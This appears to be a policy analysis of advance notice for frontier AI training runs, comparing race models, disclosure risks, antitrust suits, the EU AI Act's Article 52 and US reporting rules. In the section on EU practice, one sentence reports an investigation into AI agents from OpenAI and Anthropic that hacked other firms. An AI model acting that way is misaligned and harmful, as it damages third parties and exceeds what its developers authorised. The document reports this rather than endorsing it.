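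The historical cases in the paper are suggestive, but they illustrate its model rather than test it. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had not been in a hurry. After the launch he gave the American programme priority, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without setting off a race.

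In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build long-range missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible information might have prevented this race. However, the Americans learned the truth in 1961 and still had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so accurate information was not enough to stop them. The episode is a better argument against boasts that nobody can check than for disclosure, since a developer that exaggerated its next model could make its rivals rush for no reason.

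### Whether the models apply to a notice sent only to a government

In both models, "public" information means that every competitor knows every other competitor's capability. A confidential letter to a government office does not make information public in this sense. If the office keeps the letter secret, rival developers learn nothing new, so they have no reason under either model to change their precautions.

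The race models' results are more worrying if the government is itself racing other governments. If a ministry learned from a notice that its country's companies were behind, it might press them to hurry. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states which know their own capability are never safer than states which don't. But most governments with frontier developers already have a rough idea of where they stand from the AI models on sale.

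A government can also do things that no racer in the race models can, such as ordering a company to restore its precautions or helping hospitals update their software. The models treat the harm from a disaster as fixed, so they leave out the main reason for giving notice, which is that people outside the race can reduce the harm by preparing. They also assume that racers know capabilities exactly, whereas a notice contains some dates, an amount of computation and an uncertain forecast.

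Developers can feel that they are racing even without a notice. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. A public notice could increase that pressure, particularly if it included a release date and an impressive forecast, but a confidential notice probably wouldn't increase it much.

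### Spies and saboteurs

Belfield argues that a one-gigawatt cluster is too conspicuous to hide. This is persuasive for the cluster's location, but satellite images and electricity use can't show which model is being trained there or how close it is to being finished. A public notice that gave both the cluster and the training dates would reveal that information.

Knowing when training will end would help a thief, because a model is worth most when its training is nearly complete. The advantage is limited, since the developer keeps the finished model on its systems for weeks or months of testing and internal use, and the thief could steal it at any point in that period. A saboteur who wants to corrupt the training data has to act before the developer finishes assembling it. A notice published on the first day of pretraining would therefore come too late to help the saboteur, but one published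 six months earlier might help.

Cruder sabotage could include cutting the power, but the developer would then lose only the work done since it last saved a copy of the model. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, each lost day costs about $5 million, in a run that costs $430 million. Lasting damage to the chips or power equipment would be far more serious, but an attacker could cause it on almost any day of the year without knowing the training schedule.

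Publishing the location of a very large site therefore adds little risk, because satellite images already show it, but publishing the dates adds some. Publishing locations is riskier for a developer that rents chips or spreads a run across several ordinary data centres, because a list of sites could lead an attacker to a model that satellite images wouldn't help them find.

Describing a developer's security measures can reveal weaknesses that satellites could not find. Governments still have a reason to ask about them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which Belfield quotes, argued that officials could not rely on a model without knowing that it would withstand attempts to disable or manipulate it. But an office that held every frontier developer's training dates, sites and security weaknesses would be a more attractive target than any one company. It would be safer for the office to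 collect only what it needed, such as the level of protection each company had reached, and leave the technical plans with the companies.

Criminals might also benefit from a capability forecast, such as a prediction that a model due in four months will be good at finding software flaws. They couldn't use the model until they had access to it, though they might hurry to exploit flaws they already knew about. Defenders could start updating their systems at once, so the forecast helps them more, provided they act on it.

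### Release dates, costs and share prices

A rival that knew a release date could bring forward its own launch, perhaps by shortening its safety tests. Customers might also put off signing a contract if they knew a better model was four months away. Either would hurt the developer, so a company could reasonably want to keep the exact date from the public.

Competitors can estimate the cost of a training run from the amount of computation because they know roughly what a chip costs to rent. If the company in the example announced 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, they could work out the $430 million figure. If it announced only that the run would fall between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, they could only place the cost between about $140 million and $1.4 billion. The public would still learn that the run would cross the lower threshold.

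Companies' worries about disclosing their data are less straightforward. Belfield points out that a developer may have paid for data its rivals don't have, and that critics accuse developers of training on copyrighted work without permission. A description of the data could give copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit, which would hurt the company but not necessarily the public.

Information about a coming model can also move share prices. *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public could value the company at about $1.4 trillion. If a forecast changed that value by 1 per cent, the change would be $14 billion, more than thirty times the cost of the example run. Officials who received the forecast confidentially could profit by trading shares in the developer, its rivals or its chip suppliers,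 so they would need strict rules against it. Publishing the forecast avoids that problem by informing everyone at once, but it also gives a company that is about to sell shares a reason to exaggerate.

The same report describes a lawsuit that four non-profit organisations filed in San Francisco in November 2026 to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and two other companies from developing or deploying new models. If developers published the start dates of their training runs, groups like these would know when to ask for an urgent court order. The groups would welcome this effect of advance notice, which developers would consider a drawback.

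### Telling the government, the public or a competitor

American competition law does not stop a company from slowing down or from telling officials what it plans. The main legal risk comes from agreements with competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts apply it in two ways. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", meaning a court won't consider any justification. For others, a court uses the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

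Holland & Knight's analysis concerns "pacing agreements", in which AI companies would jointly slow their development so that safety research could catch up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for such coordination in an essay on 12 September 2026. A court could see such an agreement as a limit on output, in which case even an excellent safety argument would probably fail. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. Companies are in a much better legal position if their agreement commits them to fund safety research together but lets each decide its own timetable.

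A training notice differs greatly from a pacing agreement because the company decides on a run by itself and reports the decision. Belfield concludes that sharing sensitive information with governments or the public should not raise competition concerns, but that sharing it privately with selected competitors might. This distinction is sensible, and the design from Kolt and colleagues is consistent with it because details of upcoming runs go only to governments.

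However, Belfield may be too confident about public statements. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Huamani reports that they rely heavily on the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreeing with the essay the day it appeared. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the accusation as "publicly agreeing" to slow down. The plaintiffs say this reduces the value of their subscriptions. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

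Amodei had suggested that the government grant a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies need not wait for one, and the Trump administration rejected the idea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. SpaceXAI then tried to split its part of the case from the rest and move it to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October, according to Koenig's *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (2026). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton's *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (2026). This procedural decision leaves open whether the companies made an agreement or broke the law.

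Until a court answers those questions, a careful developer would keep its notice to facts about its own plans, such as "We will begin a run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in March." A notice that said "We will wait until June if our competitors do the same" would invite an agreement, and if a rival publicly accepted, plaintiffs would have evidence of one. A legal duty to give notice would further protect the developer, because it could show that it was obeying the law and not signalling to its rivals.

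### Ways to limit the damage

Publishing combined figures for the whole industry would not work well as a compromise, because there are too few frontier runs. If four companies each do one or two a year, a quarterly total will often cover only two runs, and a company that did one of them could subtract its own figure to learn its rival's exactly. An annual total would hide more, but it wouldn't help anyone prepare for a particular model. Wide ranges for each run, such as 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP and a three-month period for the release, protect secrets better and are more useful.

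Companies could instead send their notices to an independent body, such as a testing organisation. It could plan its evaluations around them, and companies might trust it more than they trust a regulator. Passing one company's plans to another would bring back the legal risk. Steptoe, another law firm, warns that competitors who feed confidential information into a shared AI tool may create a "hub" that reveals their strategies to each other, which can be a problem even without a specific agreement. A&O Shearman cites American action over an alleged arrangement of this type against Agri Stats, which compiles figures from meat producers. Neither firm is writing about safety bodies, but a body that sent every developer a table of the others' training dates would face similar suspicions, so it should not share companies' information with their competitors.

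Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's, could learn about an upcoming training run without any formal notice. Amodei proposed them as the first step in his plan, and Anthropic has committed to having them. Holland & Knight points out that this step requires no coordination between competitors. If one organisation placed evaluators in several companies, it would have to keep each company's plans secret from the others.

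Filing plans confidentially with a government is the best way to limit racing and protect commercial secrets, but it lets far fewer people prepare. Officials can partly make up for this by giving instructions without explaining them. For example, a hospital can update a vulnerable system by March without knowing which company's model is coming. This doesn't work for a school or a job centre, which needs to know what the model may be able to do. The public also can't tell whether officials acted on the notice. The United States accepts similar drawbacks when it restricts public access to accident scenarios for chemical plants.

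Delayed publication restores some of that scrutiny, and the right delay depends on what competitors could do with the information. Suppose pretraining takes 90 days and the later stages take another 60. A rival that learned of the run on the first day could pretrain a new model and still have 60 days for the later stages before the release. If it learned on day 90, it could not finish pretraining in time, although it might rush out a model it had already trained. Publishing on day 90 would still give schools and hospitals two months' notice, more than they usually get now.

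A developer could combine these methods by giving its government the full notice before the run, publishing wide ranges and the names of its evaluators when pretraining ends, and publishing the original notice, without the security details, when it releases the model. The last document would come too late to help anyone prepare for that model, but outsiders could compare the forecast with the result and learn how far to trust the company's next forecast.

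## The European Union's duty to notify

The European Union already requires companies to file a confidential notice of some training runs. Under its AI Act, a company that trains a large enough general-purpose model for the European market must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, often before training ends. The Commission's AI Office supervises these companies. The company can start the run without waiting for a reply or approval.

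### Which models the duty covers

The Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models "with systemic risk". The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. A company can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold. The Commission must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date, but it was still 10^25 in the text dated 27 July 2026 on the Commission's *Article 51* page.

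### When the two weeks begin

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met". Because of that last clause, the two weeks can begin before the model has crossed any threshold, which makes advance notice possible.

*Recital 112*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the reasoning. Training takes a lot of planning, including allocating computing power up front, so companies can know before they finish training that a model will cross the threshold. Early notice lets the AI Office anticipate the model's release and start talking to the company. This matters most for a model that anyone will be able to download, since the rules are harder to apply after release.

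The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a procedure for this. A company should estimate its total training computation before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the company has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the company should keep tracking its actual and expected computation in case the total later exceeds the threshold. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

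The example run crosses 10^25 FLOP after about 2.9 days, and the company releases the model on day 150, after 90 days of pretraining and 60 of later stages.

| What starts the two weeks | Last day to notify | Pretraining already done | Time left before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run crosses 10^25 FLOP | Day 17 | 19% | 133 days |
| The company finishes its estimate the day before the run | Day 13 | 14% | 137 days |
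| The company settles its plans 60 days before the run | 46 days before the run | None | 196 days |

Even the latest of these dates is early by current standards, since METR received GPT-5 only four weeks before release. But the guidelines don't specify how long before the run a company should make its estimate. A company that reserved its chips in January for a run in June could leave the formal calculation until the end of May and claim that it didn't know the total until then. Recital 112 makes that claim hard to defend, because it links what a company can know to the allocation of computing power. The AI Office would still need the company's internal plans to prove that it knew earlier.

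### What the notice contains

The notice can be very short. The European Commission asks for the estimated computation, to two significant figures, and a description of how the company estimated it. This covers one of the eight kinds of information on Belfield's list. The company doesn't have to give the dates of the run, the location of the cluster, the expected capabilities or the names of outside testers.

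How much an official can learn from the description depends on the method the company chooses. If the company works from chips, utilisation and training time, the official can check those figures against each other, as in the earlier example. If it works from parameters and tokens, the description doesn't show when or where the run will happen.

The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30 per cent, in the company's best judgement. For the example run, an honest company could report 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 3.1 × 10^26, and would have to notify either way. The margin matters only near the threshold. A company could estimate 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith, file nothing, and find that the run used 10^25. It would then have to notify, but too late to give early warning.

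Officials probably learn more from what follows the notice than from the notice itself. A company with a model in this class must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. It can show compliance by following the voluntary code of practice that the EU published in July 2025. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* lists Anthropic among the signatories and says that guidance on reducing these risks includes releasing a model in stages to vetted users. Any of the notices in the table would leave ample time for the code's 20 business days of evaluation.

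The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Companies that don't sign must explain how they comply by other means and may receive more requests for information. The Commission also encourages informal cooperation during training and expects companies to report proactively. A cooperating company could therefore tell the AI Office its dates, capability forecasts and testing plans, but the company would largely decide what to discuss.

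### Contesting the classification

When it gives notice, a company can also argue that its model, exceptionally, doesn't present systemic risk, for example because it will be well behind the most advanced models. The European Commission then expects the company to include test results, either actual or forecast (from scaling laws, for example). It also strongly advises the company to describe the model's size, data and training techniques, and the tools the model will use.

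A company that accepts the classification can send the Commission little more than one number, while a company that says its model is unremarkable has to forecast the model's abilities. As a result, the Commission could learn more about a mediocre model than about the most capable one.

Companies have little reason to dispute that a model presents systemic risk merely to gain time, because they bear the burden of proof and their duties continue while the Commission considers their arguments. A company can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards a dangerous model with good safeguards as still presenting systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the company, but the company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

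The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified it about. It may act by itself or after an alert from a scientific panel, using criteria that include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the amount of computation and the types of input and output, according to Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*. A company that should have notified the Commission may face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. But designation can't restore the time lost when a company fails to notify, since the Commission has to find out about the model first.

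### Whether computing power is still a good trigger

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Nicholas Caputo of the University of Oxford argued in early 2025 that laws like the AI Act assume companies improve their models mainly by making pretraining larger, which was becoming less true. When companies worked that way, regulators could track the chips and roughly predict what the resulting models would be able to do. Companies were now getting better results from "reasoning" systems, which work through a problem at length before answering. Caputo thought the 10^25 threshold would miss these gains unless the Act's reference to cumulative computation was "stretched quite far" by regulators.

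The European Commission tells companies to count, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including everything that directly updates its parameters. Reinforcement learning (RL) updates the parameters, so it counts. Computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by a model, also counts unless the data are publicly accessible. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100. By the same logic, it should count the failed attempts that a model makes during RL.

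Companies don't have to count tests of the finished model, failed experiments or the training of separate models that score answers during RL. They can also leave out the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one. Suppose a second company trains a small model on answers from the example model, using 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate the answers and 5 × 10^24 to train on them. Its total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so it doesn't have to give notice, even if the small model inherits much of the ability of the example model, which took 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP to pretrain.

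As AI advances, a fixed threshold can also exclude capable models and include runs far smaller than those at the frontier. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer could match the results of a 10^25 FLOP run two years later with about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and would not have to notify anyone. A company with 5,000 of the chips in the example would cross the threshold in 58 days, although its run would be about a thirtieth the size of the one in the example. The AI Office would still have to read that company's notice, and perhaps its arguments for an exemption.

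In principle, high capability alone puts a model in the class. But the European Commission acknowledges that, until it adopts benchmarks or other indicators in a further legal act, only computation can trigger the duty to notify. Caputo predicted that the computation threshold would matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives officials a clear cutoff and they lack the resources to evaluate every model.

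The most serious weakness is that the duty applies only once to each model, and the Commission defines a model broadly. Everything a company does to a model after the large pretraining run, even after release, counts as work on the same model. Suppose the company in the example notifies the Commission in January, releases the model in June, and in the autumn spends another 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP training it to find software flaws. The total doubles, and the model might become far more dangerous. The company must still assess the new risks, but the guidelines don't require a second notice, so an official who had planned around the January notice would get no formal warning of the change. Caputo's objection therefore remains strong, though the Commission's method of counting answers part of it.

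Another company that does the extra training becomes responsible for a new model, and must notify, if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the example model, a third is about 10^26 FLOP. If the second company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit falls to a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. When it wrote the guidelines in 2025, the European Commission expected few modifications to reach these limits. A small company that cheaply removed a model's safeguards would use far less computation than either limit.

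### Who learns about the run

A company sends its notice to the Commission, which must protect trade secrets and information that affects public security. National regulators can ask the AI Office to obtain technical documents they need for their own supervision, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to pass a notice to national cyber agencies, governments outside the EU or independent researchers. This limits the risk that a notice will help the company's rivals, but a hospital would hear about an upcoming model only if officials decided to warn it.

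Europe's experience with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, suggests that such warnings are not automatic. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, Germany's cyber agency was the only European one that reported being in discussions with the company, according to Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă, rămâne inaccesibil*, which relays reporting by Politico. The German agency had been in contact with Anthropic for a few weeks before the announcement but had not tested the model. It is unclear whether the Commission had received a notice under Article 52 and, if so, whether it told anyone.

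Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It sets no deadline for adding a model and doesn't specify whether the list should include models still in training. In early December 2026 the list was hard to find, and the Commission may not have published it. If the list named models only after their release, it would help people check which ones the strictest rules cover, but it would come too late to help them prepare.

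### Models a company keeps for itself

The Act covers models that companies place on the EU market. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before that point, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Read strictly, the Act would not cover any unfinished model, so the duty to notify before training ends would make little sense. The European Commission avoids this problem by treating a model's life as beginning with the large pretraining run, and by expecting notice from companies that train a model "with a view to placing it on the market".

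When notice is due therefore depends largely on what the company intends. A developer that has not decided whether to sell its model in Europe could argue that it owes no notice yet. It might decide only a few weeks before release, when most of the useful lead time has gone.

Some internal use also counts as placing a model on the market. The guidelines give the example of a model that a company uses in processes essential to a product or service for others, or in ways that affect people's rights in the EU. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the usual exception for purely internal processes doesn't extend to models with systemic risk. A company that used a secret model to run customer service for a product it sold in Europe would probably be covered. If it used the model only in California, to speed up its own research, it could make a strong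 case that the Act didn't apply. AI Frontiers expects companies to keep this kind of model to themselves.

The voluntary code of practice may reach further than the Act's market test. In April 2026, when some of Anthropic's cyber models were not available in the EU, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that signatories must assess and reduce risks from a service that might or might not be offered in Europe, according to Income Magazine's *CE*. He was speaking about risk assessment, not the duty to notify.

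### Practice since August 2026

Companies have had to send notices since 2 August 2025, and those already training a covered model on that date had two weeks to send one. For the first year, the Commission couldn't punish companies that failed to do so. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that the AI Office received information from companies during that year and discussed their safety practices with them. These talks remain the office's preferred tool. The number, senders and timing of the training notices it received do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether companies notify when they plan a run or wait until it crosses the threshold.

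On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained powers to demand information, test models, require safeguards, order a model's withdrawal and impose fines. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the AI Office hires its technology specialists on contracts renewed yearly for at most six years, while the UK's AI Security Institute can pay experts double a normal civil service salary. Early notice would give such a small unit more time to arrange an evaluation, if it had someone free to do the work.

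The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients of that set, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks.

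The Commission was still reviewing replies to its requests in October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which adds that the recipients included Chinese companies and that a request doesn't establish a breach. The requests reported so far mostly concern existing models. No fine or order over a missing training notice seems to have become public by early December.

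Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. This could be one of its better ways to discover an undeclared training run, since an employee would know about the plans long before an outsider could infer them from electricity use.

The AI Office's most prominent investigation concerns hacking incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other firms. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents. If the Commission wins this dispute, it may be better able to ask companies about unreleased models.

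*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that even good access to companies would miss important decisions. Developers decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as choices. Lena proposes a public classification that would make the choices visible without dictating them. If a company had to set out its choices before training, outsiders could see whether it later lowered its standards to meet a release date.

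Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. Like other embedded evaluators, these teams could learn about a training run without a formal notice, and about later RL stages for which Article 52 requires no new notice. They would still need permission to tell the agencies that have to prepare.

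## United States rules from 2023 to 2026

The United States once planned to collect earlier and fuller notice of training runs than the EU does. President Biden ordered this reporting in October 2023, and the Commerce Department drafted a detailed rule in 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Federal policy now relies mainly on voluntary access to nearly finished models. California, New York and Illinois have their own disclosure frameworks.

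### The duty to report planned training

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one. The order used this term for a large, general model that could seriously threaten security, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons. A company had to report any "ongoing or planned" training of such a model and how it protected the training against sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

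Because the duty covered planned training, a company could have to report before any model existed. The order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10^23 FLOP. A run of that size on 500 of the chips in the earlier example, at the same 40 per cent utilisation, would take less than six days, so a notice sent on the first day would give officials almost no time to prepare.

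Anyone who acquired or owned a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 FLOP per second, the capacity of the 100,000-chip cluster in the example. Officials could have compared these reports with the training notices, so a developer that understated its chips in one would have had to understate them in the other to avoid a mismatch. A developer could have stayed under the cluster threshold by using 50,000 chips, but its run would have taken 58 days instead of 29 to reach 10^26 FLOP, and it would still have had to report the training.

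The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer that rented computing power to train a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. Foreign developers themselves did not have to notify the department, and the providers would have had to report them whether or not they were willing to give notice.

### A law written for defence supplies

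Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to find out whether American industry can supply the country's defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was in charge of the scheme, wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which companies were developing powerful models, how reliable those models were and how well the companies protected them. The Bureau also wanted to prepare the defence industry for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons.

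This reasoning limited who could benefit from a notice. The Act bars officials from publishing what companies submit unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Officials who had read the notices might have given a weapons manufacturer some help, but schools and job centres would not have learned what the notices said.

The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, argued that important sections of the order went beyond the president's legal authority. Earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible shortages and production crises, and the centre thought Biden was stretching it into a power to regulate AI. Congress expressly allowed the president to require reports and to study industries, so asking companies about their plans is easier to defend than forbidding them to proceed would have been. But a permanent duty to report on the safety of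 commercial software is very different from a study of whether factories can make enough ammunition. No court appears to have settled the question before Trump revoked the order.

### What companies are known to have filed

On 26 January 2024 the Bureau issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning these models. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said the same day that companies would have to tell the government every time they trained a new large language model and share their safety results. She didn't say what officials would do with the information.

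At least some companies evidently answered the survey, because the Bureau later wrote in the Federal Register that it had collected information through it. The Bureau did not name the companies or disclose how many training runs they reported. In September 2024, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, and that developers had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train all or virtually all models then in use. If the second estimate was right, the public had probably not yet seen any model reported in the survey as above the threshold.

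The United States government probably received some advance notice of frontier training in 2024. That would be the best available test of whether notice helps anyone prepare, but the Act kept the reports confidential, and the public record doesn't show whether any agency hired an evaluator, updated a system or warned a hospital because of them.

### A notice every quarter

In September 2024 the Bureau proposed to make the survey a regular requirement. Every 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a company would email the Bureau about any training run above 10^26 FLOP, or any very large cluster, that it had under way or planned within the next six months. The Bureau would reply with questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify an unclear one.

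The first email could be short, but the Bureau's questions had to cover training plans, security, ownership of the weights and red-team results. The Bureau could add questions about safety, reliability or national security, so it could have asked for nearly everything on Belfield's list, including the expected capabilities, which the EU's notice leaves out.

The amount of warning would have depended on when the company made its plans. The table again uses the example run, with release on day 150.

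| When the company decides and starts | First notice | Time left before release |
|---|---|---|
| Decides by early April, starts on 1 October | 15 April, 169 days before the run | 319 days |
| Decides by early July, starts on 16 October | 15 July, 93 days before the run | 243 days |
| Decides in late July, starts on 1 October | 15 October, on day 14 | 136 days |
| Decides and starts on 17 July | 15 October, on day 90 | 60 days |

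A company that planned well ahead would have given the government eight to ten months' notice before release, enough time to hire evaluators or replace a hospital's oldest software. But the quarterly calendar works badly when a company decides late. In the last row, the notice arrives after pretraining has ended, whereas the EU's two-week limit would have required notice by day 17. A rule that combined the American six-month horizon with the European deadline would work better than either rule alone.

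The proposal also covered training after release better than the EU's rules did. It defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and gave a form of reinforcement learning as an example. A company that put its released model through another run above 10^26 FLOP would have had to notify the Bureau again. But the proposal didn't say clearly whether separate runs on the same model would count together. A company could use 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and the same again for reinforcement learning, and argue that neither run crossed the threshold, although the total was 1.6 × 10^26.

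The Bureau expected companies to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of one employee's time. This is far less than the earlier estimate for Belfield's list. A company that ignored the rule would have risked civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*.

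### Too little information, or too slow

Some critics thought the scheme would miss important models. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, pointed out in January 2024 that a model can be dangerous without crossing a compute threshold.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, welcomed the proposed rule but thought three months was too long to wait for reports of unexpected abilities. Its formal comment to the Bureau, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), asked that companies report a dangerous ability within one week of discovering it if they would not reasonably have expected it. Under the proposal, officials might not have heard about an ability that appeared on 16 April until 15 July, unless they asked. Since developers predict capabilities poorly, this change would probably have improved preparedness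 more than a longer forecast at the start.

Chaudhry also wanted a confidential channel for employees who thought their company's report was misleading, and a registry of large collections of advanced chips. Chipmakers would report large sales and data centres would report the chips they held, so officials could compare both with what developers claimed. Security features built into the chips could later help confirm where they were. These measures address false notices whose figures are consistent, which checking the arithmetic alone can't expose. They would also have turned a modest reporting rule into a much larger system for tracking hardware, which might have strengthened the legal objection.

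The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and lawyers at Hinckley Allen expected a final rule within months. The Bureau does not appear to have issued one before Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, or to have revived the proposal since. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could use the Act to try again as long as Congress keeps it in force.

### From 90 days to 30

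The Trump administration returned to the subject in spring 2026, largely because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much a model could help hackers. In May, journalists obtained accounts of a draft executive order. Under the draft, companies would have given the government access to frontier models 90 days before public release, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*, and some companies wanted to cut this to 14 days.

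Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump had received calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. On 2 June he signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary scheme with up to 30 days of access.

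The three figures imply quite different things about the model that officials would receive. In the example:

| Access before release | Day the government receives the model | How far the model has got |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, in the draft | Day 60 | Two-thirds of the way through pretraining |
| 30 days, in the signed order | Day 120 | Halfway through the later stages |
| 14 days, as some companies wanted | Day 136 | About three-quarters of the way through the later stages |

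With 90 days, the company would have had to hand over an unfinished model or, if officials wanted at least a fully pretrained one, delay its release by a month. The draft might therefore have given the government notice of some training runs as a side effect. Companies understandably objected to that on commercial grounds. But the 14 days they preferred would still have been longer than most of the documented testing periods for recent models, and 30 days is close to the 20 business days in the EU's code.

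The 30 days also end earlier than many news reports suggested. Under the order's text in the Federal Register, they end when the company releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. If those partners had the model for a month before the public did, the government in the example would receive it on day 90, just as pretraining ended.

ITPro also reported that the draft would have asked developers to keep the government updated on incoming models, which sounds much closer to a training notice. It is unclear how much of this request survived in the signed order. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found only two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order: the shorter access period and a new requirement that officials consult the Secretary of Commerce.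 The request for updates may have become the clause that allows developers to ask whether a model "under development" falls within the scheme.

### Why the 2026 order gives less warning

The 2023 order defined the models it covered by the amount of computation used to train them, which a company can estimate before training. The 2026 order uses cyber ability instead. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" with the help of classified tests. These tests can only be run on an existing model, so the agency can't apply them before training begins. A developer could submit a copy saved partway through training, but would probably have little reason to unless it already suspected that the model was dangerous.

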